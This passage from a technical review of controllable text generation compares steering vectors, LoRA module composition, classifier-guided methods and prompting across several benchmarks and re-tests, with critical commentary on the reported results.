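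Overlap of this size occurs in practice. Ogasawara and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. They also tried to reduce sycophancy while increasing warmth, and measured how often the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer:

| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
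| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with separate coordinates | 51.5% | 42.0% |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warm answers, and adding the warmth vector w restored few of them. The last row uses the paper's remedy, which describes the relevant part of an activation with two coordinates, one for the amount of each steering vector it contains. The program changes each coordinate separately and converts the result back to an activation. Adding 1 to the warmth coordinate is the same as adding w, so the new coordinates alone can't remove the overlap between the two vectors. The improvement probably comes from how the method chooses the size of each change.

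The result is still less warm than the unsteered model. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a real connection between warmth and sycophancy. The warmth vector was also weak, adding only 4.5 points on its own.

### Adding modules

*Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* compares three ways of combining LoRA modules that developers trained separately. Each module i adds a correction BᵢAᵢx to the output of a frozen weight matrix W₀. With N modules and a constant s, the two methods that combine outputs are

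summing outputs: y = W₀x + s Σ BᵢAᵢx

averaging outputs: y = W₀x + (s / N) Σ BᵢAᵢx

They differ only in strength, since the sum is N times the average. Averaging weights merges the modules into one before generation. If the program averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, two modules produce

¼ (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

Each module's own correction then has a quarter of its original strength, and the two mixed terms are corrections that nobody trained. The study's formulas don't show this separate averaging, but it would explain why the study treats averaging weights and averaging outputs as different methods.

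The first experiments combined modules for the *same* attribute. Three sentiment modules had each learned from a different collection of reviews. These are the shares of texts with the requested sentiment for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Modules | Openings from reviews | Other openings |
|---|---|---|
| Best single module (Yelp) | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| Three, outputs summed | 94.7% | 80.6% |
| Three, outputs averaged | 89.2% | 71.7% |
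| Three, weights averaged | 89.7% | 74.2% |

Summing did best of the three methods, largely because it applies stronger control. The three modules push in similar directions, so summing them strengthens the sentiment control, while averaging keeps it near the level of one module. In the weight-averaging results for both Llama models, the module trained on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, got exactly the same scores on all three review collections whether it was merged with the Yelp module or with a module trained on IMDb. Merging with different modules should hardly ever produce identical scores, so those figures deserve some caution.

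Combining a sentiment module with a topic module is a better test of interference, and no method was reliably best. With every method, only about a fifth to a quarter of texts had both attributes right. When the program summed the two modules' outputs, sentiment control on a set of short openings stayed at about 87.5% for Llama 3, but fell from 89.5% to 75.6% for Llama 3.1 and from 83.2% to 59.8% for Mistral 7B. Topic control fell by 4 to 8 points in all three models.

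### Conflicting attributes or a failing method

A method may control two attributes poorly because they conflict, so that few or no good texts have both. For example, no text can contain six required words within a five-word limit. Or good texts with both attributes may exist, but the method fails to produce them. Mistral's loss of sentiment control is a failure of the method, because people write positive reviews about every topic.

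In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) chose pairs of attributes that people can easily tell apart and controlled them with prompts. Each prompt requested one or two attributes at levels from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 compared the resulting texts in pairs to rank them by one attribute. The score is the rank correlation between the requested order and this ranking, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.9 if two neighbouring levels are swapped. It measures only order, so a model could score 1 even if levels 3 and 4 were almost the same.

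These are the results for stories, with the score for one attribute alone followed by its score when the prompt also set the other:

| Attribute (and the other one in the prompt) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.36 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Persuasiveness (humour) | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.97 → 0.69 | 0.93 → 0.85 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
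| Politeness (clarity) | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |

Labroo and colleagues count these drops as failures of control, whether or not a model represents the attributes separately internally. Differences between the models support this view. If humour and persuasiveness excluded each other, Qwen's control of humour should also have collapsed, but it hardly changed. Llama's score for clarity in written arguments was −0.02 even when the prompt set no other attribute, perhaps because a model trained to write clearly won't produce unclear text on request. All three models are small and no longer recent, so current large models may combine attributes better.

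Some methods check for interference and try to repair it. C3TG, from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C3TG*, covers 17 kinds of emotion, style, tone and topic. It first combines the next-token probabilities Qᵢ of several models, each a Llama 2 fine-tuned for one attribute:

P(token) ∝ Π Qᵢ(token)^(λᵢ / Λ)

Here λᵢ is the weight of an attribute and Λ is the sum of all the weights. With two equal weights, the formula gives the square root of the product of the two probabilities. A word with probabilities of 0.64 and 0.01 scores √0.0064 = 0.08, while a word with a probability of 0.16 from both models scores 0.16. The formula therefore favours words that suit every attribute fairly well over words that suit one very well and another badly.

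C3TG then has a model rewrite the text up to three times, guided by classifier scores C between 0 and 1. It tries to lower

E = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ(new text) − targetᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ(new text) − Cⱼ(old text)|

The first sum measures the distance from the targets, and the second penalizes changes in attributes that should stay the same. With all weights equal to 1 and a target of 0.90 for joy, a text with a joy score of 0.60 starts with E = 0.30. A rewrite that raises joy to 0.85 but lowers politeness by 0.15 has E = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so it counts as an improvement. If politeness had fallen by 0.30, E would be 0.35 and the rewrite would count as worse.

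On short stories, C3TG averaged 90.4% accuracy, only slightly above a plain prompt at 89.5%. It needed both stages, since the combined probabilities alone reached 65.2% and the rewriting alone reached 59.4%. Without the penalty for side effects, accuracy fell to 78.5%.

Li and colleagues also set two harder tasks, one with opposed emotions (fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0) and one with similar attributes (romance and love, both at 0.7). "Drift" is the average change in the attributes that had no target:

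| Method | Distance from target, fear and joy | Drift | Distance from target, romance and love | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Arithmetic, which combines several models' predictions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prompt | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Fear and joy did not exclude each other, since a story can easily contain both. C3TG did best on every measure, but the attributes it wasn't targeting still changed by about twice as much as the targeted ones differed from their intended values. The comparison may also favour C3TG, because it rewrites text to reach particular classifier scores and the evaluation uses classifiers too.

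### A control code that only satisfies the classifier

A method can also fail completely while its own measurements look perfect. Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found such a case in *concept-bottleneck* generation, where all control passes through a short list of numbers called a code. The system has three trained parts:

- An encoder turns a text into a code, with a separate block of numbers for each attribute.
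- Small classifiers read each attribute from its block.
- An injector uses the code to change the activations of a generator, which learns to reproduce the text.

During training, every code comes from a real text, but a user who wants a new text has only labels, such as "negative" and "past tense". *Classifier inversion* turns these labels into a code by starting from an initial code and adjusting it until the classifiers assign it those labels.

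Suppose sentiment is encoded as a single number c, positive reviews have values around 2, and the classifier computes P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c)). The classifier gives 88% at c = 2 and 99.995% at c = 10. An optimizer that only raises this probability will push c towards 10, but no review in the training data had such a code, so the injector never learned to handle it.

Bing and Shao measured this effect on restaurant reviews with four attributes: sentiment, tense, cuisine and a label for the writer's gender. Inverted codes lay 3 to 7 times as far from the centre of the training codes as codes that worked. In Llama 3.2 1B, inverted codes changed the activations 40 times as much, on average, as the code of a real review. The output repeated itself or drifted away from restaurants, and a language-model judge found no fluent review among 20 samples. Average accuracy over the four attributes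 was 41% to 47% on four generators, compared with 42.5% for random choice.

The developer would notice the problem only in the generated text, because training had gone normally and the classifiers had labeled the code as having every requested attribute. Other methods that follow a classifier's gradient, such as PPLM, usually include a term that rewards fluency or closeness to normal activations, which can hide this weakness. When Bing and Shao added a penalty for distance from the training codes, accuracy rose to 57% on GPT-2 and 53% on Llama.

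A simpler method worked better. After training, a small network was fitted in less than a minute to predict the average code for each combination of labels. On the same combinations, its codes gave 68% accuracy on GPT-2 and 82% on Llama. They also worked better than the code of a single real review in nearly every test. A single review's code includes details specific to that text, and in GPT-2 Medium these details varied more (0.43) than the average codes for different combinations did (0.33). Averaging the codes of 256 matching reviews removed these details and gave almost the same accuracy as the network.

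### Combinations absent from training

The small network can also predict codes for combinations that were not in its training data. If the codes for negative and positive reviews differ by roughly the same amount for every cuisine, the network can add that difference to the positive code for a cuisine that had only positive reviews in training. This kind of addition explained 32% to 48% of the variation in the codes, and most of the rest seems to be detail from individual reviews.

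The reviews have 40 possible combinations of labels. Bing and Shao trained their system either on 39 of them or on half, tested it on the missing ones, and compared it with published results. All the systems in this table use GPT-2 Medium:

| Method | One combination missing | Half of the combinations missing |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| FUDGE | 41.7% | 40.4% |
| CTRL | 68.3% | 65.3% |
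| Meta-CTRL, a version of CTRL | 68.7% | 65.8% |
| Concept bottleneck with average codes | 61.5% | 59.5% |

PPLM and FUDGE did no better than chance. CTRL, which names every attribute in a control code, lost only three points when half the combinations were missing. It also beat the concept bottleneck on the same generator. The concept bottleneck reached 76.1% and 69.5% with the newer Llama 3.2 1B, but that model is about three times as large.

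All these percentages are averages over the four attributes, so the share of texts with the whole combination right is lower.

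## Direct comparisons of the methods

Developers usually test a new method against a few older ones, on tasks they chose themselves. Broader comparisons apply many methods to one model, or run many published systems under the same conditions. In comparisons on one model, a written prompt usually does best. But when Lorandi and Belz re-tested twelve published systems, several specialized ones did better than prompts.

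### Prompts and discriminators on one model

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared prompts with four methods that guide each token, including FUDGE, DExperts and NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic completes the text for each candidate token and scores the result, so it needs no classifier for unfinished texts. The study also introduced ConGenBench, a collection of 17 datasets for testing control.

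The main model was Mistral 7B, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The simplest prompt gave the opening of a text and asked the model to continue it with a positive sentiment. Each method continued 50 openings, and three people rated every text from 1 to 10. Ashok also wrote continuations by hand.

| Method | Model | Positive sentiment | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | – | 8.04 | 7.48 |
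| No control | Mistral | 7.26 | 7.60 |
| DExperts | Mistral | 7.39 | 6.84 |
| FUDGE | Mistral | 7.63 | 7.25 |
| FUDGE | Mistral Instruct | 7.49 | 7.10 |
| NeuroLogic | Mistral Instruct | 7.53 | 7.24 |
| Best of several outputs | Mistral Instruct | 7.67 | 7.34 |
| Prompt with two examples | Mistral Instruct | 7.69 | 7.41 |
| Prompt without examples | Mistral Instruct | 8.11 | 7.44 |

The prompt without examples did best, level with the human writer. But the scores are close, and uncontrolled text already scored 7.26, so the raters can't have strictly treated 1 as negative and 10 as positive. The order of the methods is more informative than the size of the gaps between their scores.

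The pattern was similar for other attributes. For world news as a topic, the prompt scored 7.89, Ashok 7.84 and FUDGE 7.14. For sensationalism, the prompt scored 7.20, Ashok 7.24, FUDGE 7.18 and uncontrolled text 7.08, so the sensationalism test hardly separated the methods. Irony was harder for the model; the prompt scored 7.65 and Ashok 7.91.

### How AxBench combines three scores

AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, covers 500 concepts and compares prompts with both fine-tuning and steering vectors. Studies of steering seldom include fine-tuning, as Ostermann and colleagues point out. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept (c), for relevance to the request (r) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the *harmonic mean* of the three:

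score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, relevance and fluency, and it is zero if any of the three is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives two examples from its own tests. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol gave the right answer and added a warning about drinking. It got 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score was 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China described Beijing. It got 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.

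The lowest score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on all three ratings. The share of a method's answers that score above zero therefore can't be larger than its average score. For example, an average of 0.24 means at least 76% of answers failed completely on at least one rating.

### Prompts, fine-tuning and vectors on AxBench

Wu and colleagues used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They trained each fine-tuned module on 72 example answers per concept and had another language model write the prompts. LoReFT, a method related to LoRA, trains a module that edits activations along a few directions.

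| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

The prompt and LoReFT scored equally well on the smaller model. The prompt's lead comes entirely from the larger model, which follows instructions better, while most other methods' scores hardly changed with model size. The researchers also gave the vectors an advantage by tuning their strength for each concept, which isn't possible with a prompt.

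A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering text towards it. Given one text with the concept and one without, a linear classifier trained on the activations ranked them correctly 94% of the time. When Wu and colleagues used the direction it had learned as a steering vector, it scored 0.098, lower than the sparse autoencoder.

### Better-chosen autoencoder features

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders because it relied on poor automatic descriptions of their features. They started instead from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their own questions with terms such as "baseball". Their program matches a feature to a tag if the feature is active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag, but rarely active in other posts. It then drops tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that seem to have little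 influence on the model's output, and keeps the 50 best matches.

On Gemma 2 9B, features from several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompts. But the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, and nobody trained LoRA on the new ones. The new concepts are probably easier, since prompts also scored higher on them than on the old ones, and "baseball" is a simpler request than many automatically generated descriptions.

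Easier concepts can't explain all of the gain, because the features that Jørgensen and Hansen's program selected still steered better than randomly chosen ones when they used the original descriptions. They also list tuning each feature's strength separately as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues had already chosen the strength separately for each concept. The improvement therefore more likely comes from the choice of features and concepts.

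The result may not hold for other models, because the researchers couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its autoencoders. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think the method is mainly useful for research.

### Broad and specific requests

Prompts and vectors differ most when the request is very specific. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, built a benchmark called SteerEval to measure this. It has 72 concepts in three areas (personality, sentiment and features of language), each at one of three levels. For enthusiasm, the levels are:

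1. what to express: high enthusiasm
2. how to express it: celebratory emphasis
3. the exact words: include "hooray"

Another language model rated the answers, this time from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again a harmonic mean. The scores are averages over the three areas and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). RePS trains a steering vector on pairs of better and worse answers.

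| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

At the broadest level, both vectors did about as well as a prompt without examples. At the most specific level, the difference of means had almost no effect, and even the trained vector's score fell by more than half. The prompts scored about 3 at every level. As with rhyme, adding the same vector at every token is a poor way to place one particular word.

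Xu and colleagues suggest that SteerEval partly explains the low scores for vectors on AxBench. Many of AxBench's concepts come from autoencoder features that concern particular words, so they resemble SteerEval's most specific level.

The training examples may matter too. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the model under test wrote the negative ones, mostly in answer to different requests. The difference of means could therefore reflect differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. In SteerEval, the two examples in each pair answer the same question in nearly the same words.

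### Twelve published systems under the same conditions

Lorandi and Belz searched the literature in September 2023 and found 110 papers that introduced a control method. Of these, 44 dealt with sentiment, topic or required words, but only ten had released both code and trained models. Lorandi and Belz dropped two with unsuitable topics, then added CTRL and PPLM, which most of the others used for comparison, and two prompted models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

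Every system continued the same openings, and each result is the average of three classifiers' scores. Prior CTG scored highest. It feeds GPT-2 Medium a soft prompt chosen from a learned space of attribute codes. BOLT optimizes a new set of logit adjustments for each text, and CAT-PAW varies the strength of its guidance from position to position.

| System | Requested sentiment | Requested topic |
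|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2, prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2, prompt with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| Falcon, prompt | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – |
| CAT-PAW | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | – | 40.6% |

The first four systems score within two points of each other on sentiment, too close to rank with confidence. On topic, Prior CTG and GeDi score much higher than the prompts.

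The topic scores of PPLM and CAT-PAW should be read with caution because they may cover only science and technology, which was the easiest topic for every system. The test also used world news, sport and business, but the list of settings includes no matching topics for PPLM and CAT-PAW in these three areas. CTRL lacks a matching topic only for world news.

### Was the DExperts run faithful?

DExperts was one of the strongest systems in its developers' tests. On neutral openings from web pages, its published success rate for sentiment was 95.4%, but Lorandi and Belz measured 50.5%.

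The test asks for positive text half the time and negative text the other half, so a system that ignores the request scores 50%, however positive its texts are. The result therefore means that the request had no measurable effect on the sentiment of DExperts' text.

Lorandi and Belz's settings may explain this result. DExperts adds α(z⁺ − z⁻) to the base model's logits, and they list α = 0.0, which removes the two experts' influence and leaves plain GPT-2. In the original sentiment tests, Liu and colleagues used α = 3.2 for positive text and −3.2 for negative text. They also found that 50.0% of plain GPT-2's continuations of neutral openings were positive.

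If the list of settings is accurate, the re-test didn't test DExperts. Lorandi and Belz say they used the settings from the original papers and treated each system's code as a black box, so a default value in the code could have gone unnoticed. The 50.5% shouldn't count as evidence against the method.

This one result also has a large effect on the study's most striking statistic, a correlation of only 0.31 between the new scores and the published ones. The comparison has just eight pairs of scores, from six systems:

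| System and attribute | Published | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |

Without DExperts, the correlation rises to about 0.74. Seven pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and some scores still differ widely from the published ones. CAT-PAW scored 27 points higher on topic than its developers reported, and BOLT scored 15 points lower on sentiment. Published scores are therefore an unreliable guide to small differences between systems, but the correlation of 0.31 understates how informative they are.

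### Sentiment and topic together

Four of the systems and another, Multi CTG, also had to produce a requested sentiment and topic in the same text. In this test, the three classifiers judged each attribute by majority vote. The last column shows the joint success rate expected if the two attributes were independent.

| System | Sentiment right | Topic right | Both right | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
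| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 51.9% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2, prompt | 87.6% | 55.7% | 48.4% | 48.8% |
| Falcon, prompt | 67.9% | 40.7% | 29.3% | 27.6% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The joint rates are almost exactly the products of the separate topic and sentiment rates. Texts with the right topic were no less likely than others to have the right sentiment, so the joint rates are low only because a text could fail on either attribute.

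Asking for both attributes also weakened Prior CTG's control of each one. By the same majority measure, its success on topic fell from 82.7% to 64.9% when a sentiment was also requested. With prompted Llama 2, success on topic was about 56% with or without a sentiment request.

Multi CTG's results match chance, which is one in two for sentiment, one in four for topic and one in eight for both together. As with DExperts, a fault in the run is a more likely explanation than the system having learned nothing, although the settings listed for Multi CTG don't reveal a cause.

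PPLM's high topic score may again come from science and technology alone. If so, its joint rate isn't comparable with the others.

### Required words and exact counts

C BART is designed to include required words, and it inserts and replaces other words around them. In the re-test, it included all four required words in every text, while Llama 2, Falcon and BOLT did so in only 27% to 29% of texts. However, its texts were less fluent, with a SLOR of 9.7 compared with 13.2 for Llama 2. The words in each set, such as "router, Linux, keyboard, server", were related to each other but often unrelated to the opening, which makes them hard to fit in naturally.

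Ashok and Póczos found counting just as hard for Mistral Instruct. These are some of their results for continuations of web text:

| Requirement | Prompt | NeuroLogic | Best of several outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 words | 72% | 5% | 2% |
| Exactly 5 words | 12% | 3% | 2% |
| Exactly 10 words | 14% | 9% | 0% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 88% | 50% | 6% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 92% | 100% | 62% |
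| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No pronouns | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The prompt could keep a text short but rarely matched an exact word count. NeuroLogic did slightly better than the prompt at two sentences and much worse at one.

The results in the last three rows seem to come from a fault in the checking program. All three methods failed every time on nouns and verbs and succeeded every time on pronouns, although ordinary English is full of pronouns. A program that always counted zero words of each kind would give these results. The figures for word and sentence counts don't have this problem.

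### Time and memory

Lorandi and Belz also timed the systems, but the texts differed in length. Dividing each time by the maximum length gives a rough time per token, assuming that the texts reached that maximum.

| System | Seconds per text, sentiment | Maximum tokens | Milliseconds per token | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 0.35 | 50 | 7 | 6.6 GB |
| DisCup | 0.50 | 20 | 25 | 5.0 GB |
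| Llama 2, prompt | 1.91 | 100 | 19 | 137.9 GB |
| GeDi | 2.84 | 100 | 28 | 9.4 GB |
| CAT-PAW | 14.69 | 50 | 294 | 3.0 GB |
| BOLT | 22.80 | 50 | 456 | 3.7 GB |

DisCup looks almost four times as fast as Llama 2 per text but is slightly slower per token. Even the per-token comparison is uneven, because Llama 2 ran on a more powerful type of graphics processor. PPLM and BOLT are slow both per text and per token. PPLM took 37 seconds per text for sentiment, and BOLT took almost five minutes per text for required words, so the researchers tested it on only 35 openings.

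The memory figures mostly reflect the base model rather than the control method. Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and needs about 138 gigabytes with or without a control prompt. A prompt adds almost no memory use for someone who already runs a large model, but running Llama 2 just to control sentiment would waste memory if GPT-2's text were good enough.

### Disagreement among measures

The ranking of the systems depends on how the results of the three sentiment classifiers are combined. Prior CTG ranks first with 92.6% and GeDi third with 91.2% when the results are averaged. If a majority of the classifiers determines the label of each text, GeDi ranks first with 97.4% and Prior CTG third with 92.4%.

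The difference comes from a classifier that Lorandi and Belz took from the Prior CTG project. On labelled restaurant and shop reviews, 98% of the texts it classified as positive were positive, but it identified only 73% of the positive texts. It therefore tends to reject positive text that the other two classifiers accept. It gave GeDi its low score of 81.0%, whereas Prior CTG scored about 92% to 93% with all three. A majority vote hides the disagreement because the other two can outvote it.

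Measures of fluency disagree even more when prompted models are included. Among the specialized systems for sentiment, perplexity and SLOR gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of −0.98 (negative because lower perplexity is better, while higher SLOR is better). Adding the prompted models weakened the correlation to −0.07. Falcon's average perplexity was far worse than Prior CTG's, at 1,911 against 75, but its SLOR was better, at 12.7 against 12.0.

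Lorandi and Belz suggest that the scoring models give low probabilities to good but unusual text, which SLOR corrects for. Averaging may also contribute. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has a perplexity of 190,000, the average is about 1,930. SLOR uses logarithms, so one such text affects it far less.

Language models make mistakes as judges too. Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards the concept of cavalry and asked it to reword "The chicken is ready to eat". The answer began with a horse that was ready to eat, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. Because the overall score was a harmonic mean, this one error gave an otherwise acceptable answer a total of 0.

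### Why the studies disagree about prompting

Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialized systems consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Ashok and Póczos, Wu and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all found that prompts performed best overall, as did Yang and colleagues in their study of eleven side effects.

The conflict is mainly about topics, where Llama 2 with a simple prompt scored almost 29 points below the best specialized system. For sentiment, it came within two points, and its text had a higher SLOR.

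One reason is that the re-test doesn't hold the model constant. The specialized systems use GPT-2 or other small models, while the prompts were given to Llama 2 and Falcon, so the results compare whole systems rather than methods. Both prompted models date from 2023 and follow instructions much less reliably than current ones. In AxBench, the score for prompts rose by half from the smaller Gemma model to the larger one, which suggests how much the choice of model matters.

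The topic definitions also favoured the specialized systems. "World", "business" and the other two topics are categories from AG News, a collection of news articles. All three topic classifiers were trained on this collection, and GeDi's developers used it too. Llama 2 was only asked for a text with, for example, a "World" topic, without an explanation of what the category covers. When Ashok and Póczos asked for world news and had people judge the results, prompting did better than FUDGE.

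The prompts were weak. In the version with examples, one sentence was used to illustrate both negative sentiment and a business topic. It said that a test article was a quarter the size of a sail that a company planned to fly in 2016, which isn't negative. Such examples may have confused the models, and they probably explain why Llama 2's success on sentiment fell from 90.7% to 82.1% when the prompt included them. In SteerEval, where the examples did show the requested attribute, they improved the average score at every level.
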